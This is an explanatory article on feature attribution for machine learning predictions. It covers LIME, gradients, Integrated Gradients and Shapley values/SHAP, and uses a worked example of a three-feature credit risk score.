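# Explaining a single model prediction: local and global feature attribution, and their limits

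## Two questions about which features matter

Feature attribution methods explain a predictive model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs. A model is a rule that takes in facts about a case and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient has flu or the risk that a borrower will not repay. Each fact, such as an applicant's income, is a feature, and the number is the output. Developers rarely write the rule themselves. They run a learning algorithm on training data, which consists of past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the rule until its outputs fit those outcomes. The resulting rule may combine several hundred decision trees or many millions of numerical weights. Anyone with access to the rule can compute its output for a given applicant, but reading through the rule will not tell them why it produced that output.

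People who ask which features matter may be asking a global question or a local one. The global question is which features the model relies on overall. A typical answer is a measure of global importance, which gives each feature one number summarising how much it matters over a population of cases. The local question is why a particular case got the output it did. A typical answer is a local attribution, which divides the output for that case among its features, giving each a number.

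Different people tend to ask the global and local questions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, assigns the global question mainly to developers, regulators and model validators, and the local one to individual customers who want to know the reason for a credit decision. Outside banking, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of a farmer who may need an explanation of one forecast to decide when to plant, while a government body setting water policy may need a view of the model's general behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the split to third parties, pairing global attribution with an auditor and local attribution with an adjudicator, who reviews a single disputed decision.

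The law can require a lender to answer the local question for an applicant it refuses. India's central bank requires lenders to give the main reasons for a rejection in writing. United States law does too, if the applicant asks. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the US rule, adds that the reasons must come from factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. A list of what matters to the model in general would not meet that standard, because a factor that weighs heavily across all applicants may have counted in this one's favour. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes an Austrian case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer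 was entitled to learn which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested that it might help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

In practice, this division of labour has been less clear. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. The main users of local explanations were the engineers who had built the models and wanted to check them before release, and none of the interviewees reported deploying a global technique. Those interviews are old now, but developers have a good reason to look at single cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and proposes that a few well-chosen explanations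 of single predictions could help with both. One of its examples is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. The explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. This pointed to a general fault, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Generalising from one case is not always safe, though, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues also noted, a feature can matter globally but not in a particular case, or the other way round.

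The global question came first. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results to make a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, observe that this one list of coefficients describes the relation between features and prediction for all cases at once. Coefficients become hard to interpret when features overlap, so in 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used game theory to share importance among overlapping features. Leo Breiman's random forests, from the same year, combine many decision trees and have no coefficients. To measure a feature's importance, Breiman shuffled its values and recorded how much accuracy the forest lost. Researchers then turned to single predictions. In 2014 Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko published work that used the same game-theoretic tool to divide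 individual outputs among features. Two years later Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form. They proposed SHAP, which applies the game-theoretic division to model outputs, as the common standard.

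### A risk score and its population

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes-or-no features. L is 1 for an applicant with a low income, D is 1 for one with high debt, and J is 1 for one with a short job history; otherwise each is 0. The score is

f = 20 + 10L + 15D + 5J + 20LD

and a higher score means a higher predicted risk. No algorithm fitted this formula to past loans, and a real credit model would have far more features. Its advantage is that anyone can check the arithmetic. One applicant has a low income, high debt and a short job history, scores 20 + 10 + 15 + 5 + 20 = 70, and receives a refusal.

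The last term, 20LD, is an interaction. Two features interact in a model when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. L times D equals 1 only when both features are 1, so the term adds 20 points only for applicants with both low income and high debt. Low income therefore adds 10 points for someone without high debt and 30 points for someone with it. High debt adds 15 points for someone without low income and 35 points for someone with it. A short job history doesn't interact with either feature, so it always adds 5 points.

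Interactions make the local question hard even for a formula this short. How many of the 70 points are due to low income depends on which feature is set to 0 first. Setting L to 0 first lowers the score from 70 to 40, a drop of 30. Setting D to 0 first lowers it to 35, and setting L to 0 after that removes only another 10. Both calculations are correct. The 20-point difference comes from the interaction between L and D, so a method that reports one number per feature needs a rule for splitting it between them.

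Comparing the applicant with other people also requires a population. Suppose half of all applicants have low income, half have high debt, and 40% have both. Suppose also that 40% have a short job history, independently of their income and debt.

| Income and debt | Share of applicants | Score if J = 0 | Score if J = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debt | 40% | 20 | 25 |
| Low income only | 10% | 30 | 35 |
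| High debt only | 10% | 35 | 40 |
| Low income and high debt | 40% | 65 | 70 |

The average score weights each possible score by the share of applicants who have it. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average score is 20 + 10 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.4 = 42.5, where the last 0.4 is the share of applicants for whom LD equals 1. No applicant scores exactly 42.5, and the refused applicant's score is 27.5 points above it.

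A distribution lists the values something can take and the share of cases that have each. The marginal distribution of a feature ignores every other feature. For debt, half the applicants are at 1 and half at 0, but this 50% chance of high debt is right only for an applicant we know nothing about. A joint distribution gives the share of cases with each combination of values, as the second column of the table does for income and debt. A conditional distribution gives the shares among only the cases that match what is already known. Low-income applicants make up 50% of the population, and applicants with both low income and high debt make up 40%, so the chance of high debt given low income is 40/50, or 80%. For an applicant without a low income, it is 20%.

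Correlation measures how closely two features go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If income and debt were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of applicants would have both marks against them. The actual share is 40%, which is 15 percentage points higher. The largest possible excess when each feature occurs half the time is 25 points, so the correlation is 15/25 = 0.6. Job history is independent of the other two features, so knowing it does not change the odds for income or debt, and its correlation with each is 0.

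Correlation and interaction are easy to confuse in this example because both involve income and debt. The interaction comes from the 20LD term in the formula, and it would remain if the lender moved to a town where income and debt were uncorrelated. Deleting that term would not change the correlation, which is a property of the population.

### The model, the data and the world

A claim that a feature matters may be about the model, patterns in the data, or causes in the world. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's postcode, but the formula has no term for it. Postcode is then irrelevant to the model. Defaults may still be more common in some postcodes than in others, which would make postcode relevant in the data. And if moving house changes nobody's ability to repay, postcode is not a cause of default. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make such distinctions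 exact by defining what it means for a feature to have no importance. In the functional sense, changing the feature never changes the model's output. In the statistical sense, the feature carries no information about the outcome, either alone or once the other features are known. These two statistical versions can differ, because postcode might predict default only by tracking income. In the predictive sense, the best achievable model is no worse without the feature. In the causal sense, intervening on the feature does not change the outcome's distribution. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as separate scientific questions and show with counterexamples that a feature can meet one definition but not another.

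Which question to ask depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast an applicant refused by a bank with a biologist looking for genes that govern how leukaemia responds to drugs. The applicant needs to know what the bank's model did, so a feature the model never uses should get no credit. The biologist has no special interest in the fitted model, which may rely on one gene from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. An explanation that spreads credit over the whole group is more useful for deciding which genes to test next.

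Low-income applicants have an average risk score of 60 and everyone else averages 25, a difference of 35 points. Changing L in the formula, with debt and job history held fixed, moves the score by at most 30 points, and by only 10 for an applicant without high debt. The average difference is larger because four out of five low-income applicants also have high debt, which adds points to their scores. The 35-point difference therefore correctly describes the population's scores but overstates the effect of income in the formula.

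All of these numbers describe the model's scores. Only repayment records could show whether low-income applicants really default more often. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% of them treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data, for instance about what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. A model's accuracy does not guarantee that this inference is right, though it makes it tempting. In simulations where they knew the true relationships, Wang and colleagues found that models of nearly identical accuracy could yield markedly different explanations, which cannot all match the one process that generated the data.

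A change in a person's life can affect the score differently from the same change made only in the formula. Suppose the refused applicant finds better-paid work. In the formula, changing L from 1 to 0 takes the score from 70 to 40. In life, the applicant may also put the extra pay towards the debt, and the score would then fall to 25, with the job history still short. Neither figure shows that the applicant has become more likely to repay, because the lender may have chosen poor weights. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose. Those assumptions are seldom stated and even less often true. Features can also rank differently depending on whether a method explains a prediction or a causal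 effect. *CAS* (2026) proposes a score for dividing up the causal effect of an intervention. On a dataset of 5,099 cases, this score ranked the features differently from SHAP, which divides up a prediction.

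## Sensitivity and contribution: two meanings of a local explanation

Even when a claim concerns only the model and a single case, "this feature matters" can mean two things. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly from its present value, so it depends only on how the model behaves near the case. Contribution is the feature's share of the difference between the output for this case and a reference output, typically the output for another case chosen for comparison. It is therefore undefined until someone chooses a reference.

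Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a formula for an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. An extra dollar adds $1.05 through the first investment and $10 through the second, so the capital is about ten times as sensitive to the second. Now suppose the investor put in $100,000 and $1,000. Compared with investing nothing, the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, and the ranking reverses. The sensitivities are what the investor needs when deciding where to put the next dollar, and the contributions show where the money came from. (Confusingly, Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global", although both concern a single case.)

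*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities also have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. If a lender starts recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the sensitivity to income becomes a thousand times larger, while income's contribution stays the same. The paper's example is sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 in the direction of x₁ and 0 in the direction of x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so measured from an output of zero, x₂ contributes the whole output. The cosine is at its peak there, so a small change in x₂ barely changes the output, even though x₂'s contribution is large.

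### Gradients

The standard measure of sensitivity is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output as feature i changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. For a neural network, one backward pass produces the whole gradient, so gradients take little compute even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

The features of the risk score are yes-or-no, so they cannot change slightly, but the formula also accepts values between 0 and 1. Its partial derivatives are 10 + 20D for low income, 15 + 20L for high debt and 5 for short job history. These equal 30, 35 and 5 for the refused applicant, and 10, 15 and 5 for a person with none of the three marks.

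A feature's gradient can be zero even when that feature accounts for the entire change in the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, which is the correct sensitivity, but the contribution of x relative to x = 0 is 1, because the output is 1 higher and x is the only feature.

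*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same mismatch in a regression example with known effects. For three features with linear effects, the gradient stayed close to one regardless of the feature's value, so it did not show how much the feature had added in a particular case. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, gave steadier numbers, but these were still sensitivities. Multiplying each partial derivative by the feature's value gives a contribution relative to zero if the model is linear, as with the two investments, but for the flat function at x = 2 the product is still 0.

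### LIME and its neighbourhood

LIME needs no derivatives. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to work on any model that returns an output, in four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the case. For a text, LIME deletes random words; for an image, it greys out random patches.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly it falls off.
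4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. There is usually a cap on the number of features. The coefficients are the explanation.

LIME needs a different way of making copies for tables of numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure, which splits each feature's range into four bins, picks a bin at random for each feature of each copy, and draws a value from inside it. The linear model's only inputs are whether each feature stayed in its original bin. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to that model's own, and that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the explanation depends only on the bins the case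 falls into, so it can change completely when a value crosses a bin boundary.

The weights in this version depend on how many features left their bins. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, by Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, points out that this differs from closeness in the ordinary sense. For a case with values (1, 1, 1), a copy at (1, 1, 10000) can count as closer than one at (1, 2, 2), because only one of its features has changed bins.

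A simplified LIME, applied to the risk score, shows the effect of the kernel width σ. It makes eight copies of the refused applicant, one for each combination of the three marks being on or off. It weights each copy by exp(−k/2σ²), the form used in LIME's default tabular version, where k is the number of marks switched off. It then fits a linear model to the weighted copies, with no limit on the number of features.

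| Kernel width σ | Weight of the copy with all three marks off (unaltered copy = 1) | Low income | High debt | Short job history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 5 |
| 1.3 (default for three features) | 0.41 | 21.5 | 26.5 | 5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The coefficients change with the width because low income and high debt interact. With a narrow width, nearly all the weight is on copies where at most one mark is off, so low income is mostly tested alongside high debt, where it is worth 30 points. With an unlimited width, half the copies have no high debt, and low income is worth only 10 points in those, so its coefficient is the average, 20. As the width shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 30, 35 and 5, the same numbers as the gradient. The width therefore determines whether LIME gives something close to a sensitivity or an average effect over a broad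 range of combinations. The coefficients also do not have to account exactly for the score. At the default width, the fitted model gives the applicant 66.4 instead of 70.

LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that this is too wide to be local, and the arithmetic supports this, since a copy in which every feature has changed keeps 41% of the weight of an unaltered one, however many features there are. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly curved model needs a small width, but a small width leaves many copies with almost no weight. The right width depends on the model's shape near the case, which the user of LIME doesn't know. The fitted slope is zero if all the sampled copies lie where the model is flat, as they would for Sundararajan and colleagues' function if every copy had x above 1. Garreau and von Luxburg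 also show that at certain widths the coefficient of a feature that matters can cancel to zero.

So it is hard to say in general whether LIME measures sensitivity or contribution. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an analysis of LIME on tabular data, found that its coefficients are roughly proportional to the partial derivatives, so they are sensitivities scaled by a factor that depends on the width. But in the default version for tabular data, a coefficient is closer to a contribution, because it compares the feature being in its current bin with being in any other.

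Some criticism of LIME is more clearly justified under one meaning of local explanation than the other. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. They show that LIME struggles to single out features 1 and 2 for a case where the sixth feature is negative. This is a clear failure if the explanation is meant to show what the output depends on near that case, but less clearly one if it is meant to show why the case differs from others, because some of those others get their outputs from features 3 and 4.

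### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to estimate a feature's contribution is to set that feature to its value in the reference case, run the model again and record the difference. Here the reference case is a person with none of the three marks, who scores 20. The refused applicant scores 70, so there is a gap of 50 points to explain.

Removing one mark at a time from the applicant lowers the score by 30 for low income, 35 for high debt and 5 for short job history, for a total of 70. Adding one mark at a time to the reference person raises the score by 10, 15 and 5, for a total of 30. The actual difference between their scores is 50, so the first total is 20 too high and the second is 20 too low. Both errors come from a 20-point interaction that occurs only when low income and high debt are both present. Removing either mark eliminates the whole interaction, so the first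 total counts it twice. Adding either mark alone doesn't create the interaction, so the second total leaves it out.

No choice of one number per feature can match the effect of every removal in this example, because separate numbers cannot record what the features do jointly. Removing low income and high debt together lowers the score from 70 to 25, a drop of 45, but the numbers that match the single removals are 30 and 35, which add up to 65. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the contribution methods they compare, including one-at-a-time removal, the attributions match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

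The problem shows up with images. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches and measured the effect on the classifier, the map of important regions depended on the patch size, and only large patches brought out the main subject. In another test, they deleted pixels from a handwritten digit, starting with those ranked most important. The ranking from one-at-a-time removal changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, a ranking from Integrated Gradients changed it more. Their explanation is that deleting one white pixel among many hardly matters, but deleting several together does.

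### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to divide the whole gap exactly. The method moves gradually from the reference case x′ to the input x and collects gradients on the way. Feature i receives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α measures progress along a straight line from the reference values (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its reference value and its input value. The integral is the average slope for feature i along this line, and the formula multiplies it by the total change in that feature.

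On the path from the reference person to the refused applicant, all three marks equal α. The slope for low income is 10 + 20α, which averages 20. The slope for high debt is 15 + 20α, which averages 25. The slope for short job history is always 5. Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are 20, 25 and 5, which add up to 50. Low income and high debt each get half of the interaction.

The attributions add up to the output minus the reference output, a property called completeness. It holds because each small step along the line changes the output by slope times movement, summed over all the features, and these changes add up to the total difference. The method also works for the function on which the plain gradient failed. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution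 of 1.

Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the gap, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the gap and using more points if the difference is too large.

The straight line is one of many possible paths. A path that raises low income to 1 first and then high debt gives low income 10 points and high debt 35, while the reverse order gives them 30 and 15. With the 5 points for job history, both still add up to 50. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to two features that are interchangeable in the model and share the same input value and the same reference value. Researchers have still proposed other paths, and Sarpong and Commey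 list some that adapt to the model and some that pass through blurred versions of an image.

### Two correct answers to the same question

The Shapley value instead averages the change in the model's output when a feature switches from its reference value to its actual one, over all the orders in which the features can switch. For the risk score, this gives the same result as Integrated Gradients. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods agree whenever a smooth model is a sum of single-feature effects and plain products of different features. It also gives formulas for a case where they differ, the product x₁·x₂².

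The reference case is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The partial derivatives are x₂² for the first feature and 2x₁x₂ for the second. On the straight line between the two points, both features equal α, so these derivatives are α² and 2α². Integrating them from 0 to 1 gives the Integrated Gradients attributions, 1/3 and 2/3.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can switch. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ switches and raises it to 1. If x₂ switches first, the output stays at 0 until x₁ switches. Each feature adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2.

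Both calculations are correct, and both divide the whole gap. They differ because Integrated Gradients uses the model's behaviour at intermediate values, where x₂ enters the product twice and x₁ once, so x₂ gets twice as much credit. The Shapley value uses only the corners, where each feature is 0 or 1. Squaring doesn't change 0 or 1, so at the corners the model equals x₁·x₂, and the two features are interchangeable and get equal credit. The model doesn't determine whether the intermediate values should count.

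Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace the disagreement between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value to a single property. Leaving aside some technical conditions, each method is the only one that satisfies a certain list of properties, and the two lists differ in one item. Only Integrated Gradients makes the shares proportional to the feature values whenever the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference values are zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), it gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. The property specific to the Shapley value is that increasing a feature never reduces its share if increasing it never reduces the output. No method can have both properties along with the shared ones.

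Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional split somewhat more principled in that example, but they do not say that either method is better overall. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier found the same difficulty with the function min(x₁, x₂) when the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole increase, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line between those points, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", even though they were proposing Integrated Gradients.

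### Which models each method can handle

LIME, one-at-a-time changes and the Shapley value need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model, including one that a lender can query but not inspect. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees such as random forests. A decision tree sorts a case through a series of thresholds and returns a fixed number, so its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. Adding up hundreds of trees only produces more jumps. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and doesn't exist at the jumps, so it captures none of the changes in the output.

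Neural networks are mostly suitable for integrated gradients. A ReLU network has kinks where the slope changes abruptly, but crossing a kink at a single point does not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that problems can still arise with ReLU and with functions that take a maximum. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ and x₂ are equal. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along this kink, so the gradient the formula requires does not exist anywhere on the path.

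In simulations with neural networks fitted to tabular data, Feng and colleagues found only modest differences between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, and concluded that the choice between them should depend on convenience and applicability. They recommended the Shapley value as more widely usable because tree ensembles are common for such data.

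## Shapley values and what SHAP computes

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value to cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a way for players to divide what they earn together. A game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that any group S of players would earn without the others. To explain a model's prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are available. Most models cannot run with features missing, so someone has to choose values to replace them. The simplest choice is to take those values from a single reference case, here again the person with none of the three marks.

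### Averaging over orders

The score rises from 20 to 70 as the features switch one at a time from that person's values to the refused applicant's. The three features can switch in six orders.

| Order of switching | Low income adds | High debt adds | Short job history adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, job history | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Income, job history, debt | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Debt, income, job history | 30 | 15 | 5 |
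| Debt, job history, income | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Job history, income, debt | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Job history, debt, income | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| **Average** | **20** | **25** | **5** |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Every row adds up to 50, so the averages do too. Low income adds 10 points when it switches before high debt and 30 when it switches after, and each happens in three of the six orders.

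Listing every order repeats a lot of work, because what a feature adds depends only on which features have already switched. A second formula therefore goes through the subsets S that leave out feature i:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The features in S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the rest can come after it in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. The fraction is therefore the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Low income adds 10 to the empty subset, 30 to high debt, 10 to short job history and 30 to both, so its Shapley value is 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 30/3 = 20.

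A shortcut is to split each of the four feature terms in the score's formula equally among the features in that term. Income gets 10 + 20/2 = 20, debt gets 15 + 20/2 = 25 and job history gets 5. This works for any game, provided each group's term is the group's value minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. A three-way interaction would be split into thirds.

### The axioms

Nothing in the lender's formula says that income and debt should get equal halves of the interaction. Shapley's justification was that only one division has all four of these properties:

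- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one, here 50.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- **Dummy.** A player who never adds anything gets zero. With a single reference case, a feature the formula doesn't use, such as postcode, is a player of this kind.
- **Linearity.** If one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the other two. Doubling a game doubles the shares.

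The risk score shows why these properties allow only one answer. We can treat each of its four terms as a separate game. In the game for the 20-point interaction, job history never adds anything, so it gets zero. Income and debt are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and the shares must add up to 20, so each gets 10. In each of the other three games, only one player contributes, so it gets the full amount. By linearity, each player's total is the sum of its shares in the four games, which gives 20, 25 and 5. Any game can be split into terms this way, some possibly negative, so the same argument proves the general theorem.

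Some natural-looking rules for dividing the points among the players fail. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, consider giving each player the average worth of all the groups that include it. If worth is measured in points above the reference score, this rule gives income 30, debt 32.5 and job history 22.5. The total is 85, although only 50 points are available, and job history gets 22.5 mostly because it is present when the other two raise the score.

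The completeness and symmetry axioms are easy to defend as rules for sharing a fixed amount. Linearity is harder to defend as fair, although it is convenient when the model is a sum, such as an ensemble of trees. The theorem also assumes a given value function, and Gevaert and Saeys note that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict one another.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem and its repair

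Lundberg and Lee restated the uniqueness result for explanations of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not. They asked for three properties. Local accuracy is their name for completeness: with everything present, g must equal the model's output. Missingness gives zero to any feature that was absent from the case to begin with. Consistency compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its share must not be smaller in the second. If the lender raised the interaction from 20 points to 40, for instance, income's share could not fall. (Its Shapley value would rise from 20 to 30.)

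Their theorem was that only the Shapley values have all three properties, so any other additive method must violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME at its default width violates local accuracy for the refused applicant, whose fitted score was 66.4 instead of 70. The theorem rests on a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they believed consistency implied it.

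*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows with a simple counterexample that the original three properties do not single out the Shapley values. Its rule removes the features from the case in a fixed order, which can be any order, and credits each with the resulting drop in the output. For the refused applicant, removing income first, then debt, then job history gives 30, 15 and 5. The shares add up to 50, and absent features get nothing. The rule is also consistent, because each share is what the feature adds in one situation, and consistency covers all situations. But unlike the Shapley values, it isn't symmetric. Van Batenburg's example is a model that returns 0 with neither of two features, 1 with only one and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, yet the rule gives the first one removed 2 and the other 1.

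Adding symmetry back creates another problem if it covers features that are absent from the case. Suppose feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, but the model would treat them identically. Missingness requires feature 2's attribution to be zero, and symmetry then requires the same for feature 1, so neither attribution can account for the output. Van Batenburg therefore restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present.

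The weights in Lundberg and Lee's theorem were also wrong. The theorem's sum runs over subsets that include feature i, but uses the weights for subsets that leave it out. In van Batenburg's example with two features present out of three, the shares add up to 1 instead of 2. When every feature is present, as for the refused applicant, the weight of the full subset contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Another formula in the same paper has the correct weights.

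With these repairs, van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only explanation with local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. These are the values people were already using, but the argument for them is a little weaker than it looked, because accepting consistency doesn't commit anyone to symmetry. Someone who doubts that two interacting features deserve equal credit has to be persuaded of symmetry directly.

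Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find this way of sharing credit natural. In one task, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together they earned $1 for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first man's $3 is the average of the $5 he adds if he joins before the second man and the $1 he adds if he joins after. In the other task, a sickness score was 2 with both fever and cough, 5 with only one of them and 0 with neither. The most common answers, from 52 participants in the first task and 30 in the second, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is some evidence that the axioms match intuitions about fairness in tiny games, but much weaker evidence that people can interpret the numbers for a model with fifty features.

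### A share of the distance from the average

SHAP usually compares a case with a population instead of one reference person. The value of the empty group is then the population's average output, and the SHAP values add up to the case's output minus that average. In the lender's population the average score is 42.5, so the refused applicant's SHAP values add up to 27.5 instead of 50.

Job history has no interactions and is independent of the other features, so its SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the feature's average. For the refused applicant, this is 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3 points. The average score already includes 2 of the 5 points, because 40% of applicants have a short job history. For someone with a long job history, the SHAP value is 5 × (0 − 0.4) = −2. The term 5J adds nothing to that person's score, which is therefore 2 points lower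 than it would be with an average job history.

Income and debt together get the other 24.5 points. The split between them depends on how the value function fills in one when only the other is available. Because the two are correlated, the fill-in method is a separate choice.

A SHAP value is therefore an amount of output, in the output's units, and is meaningful only relative to a particular average. Like other contributions, it need not match the effect of changing the feature. For example, income's share against the reference person is 20 points, but removing that mark lowers the output by either 30 or 10 points, depending on debt.

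### Computing the values

The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, from 8 for three features to 1,048,576 for twenty and over a billion for thirty. Each subset may also need many runs of the model, one for each case in the background data, the sample that stands in for the population. Chen (2022) notes in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every model as features are added. In practice, software either estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

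A program can estimate Shapley values by drawing orders at random. For each order, it switches the features one by one and records what each adds, then it averages the results over many orders. The contributions from each order always add up to the full gap. In the example with one reference person, job history always adds 5, so a single order gives its exact value. Income adds either 10 or 30, so an estimate from 100 random orders typically misses the true value of 20 by about 1 point, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 10,000 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse helps a great deal here. If income switches before debt in one, it switches after debt in the other, so a single pair gives exactly 20. A pair is guaranteed to be exact only for models whose interactions involve no more than two features at a time, but Chen reports that pairing works well more generally.

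KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, uses a regression like LIME's. It runs the model with different subsets of features present and fits an additive explanation to the outputs by least squares. The error for a subset with s of the d features has the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For the empty and full subsets the denominator is zero, which makes the weight infinite, so the fit has to match the model exactly at both ends.

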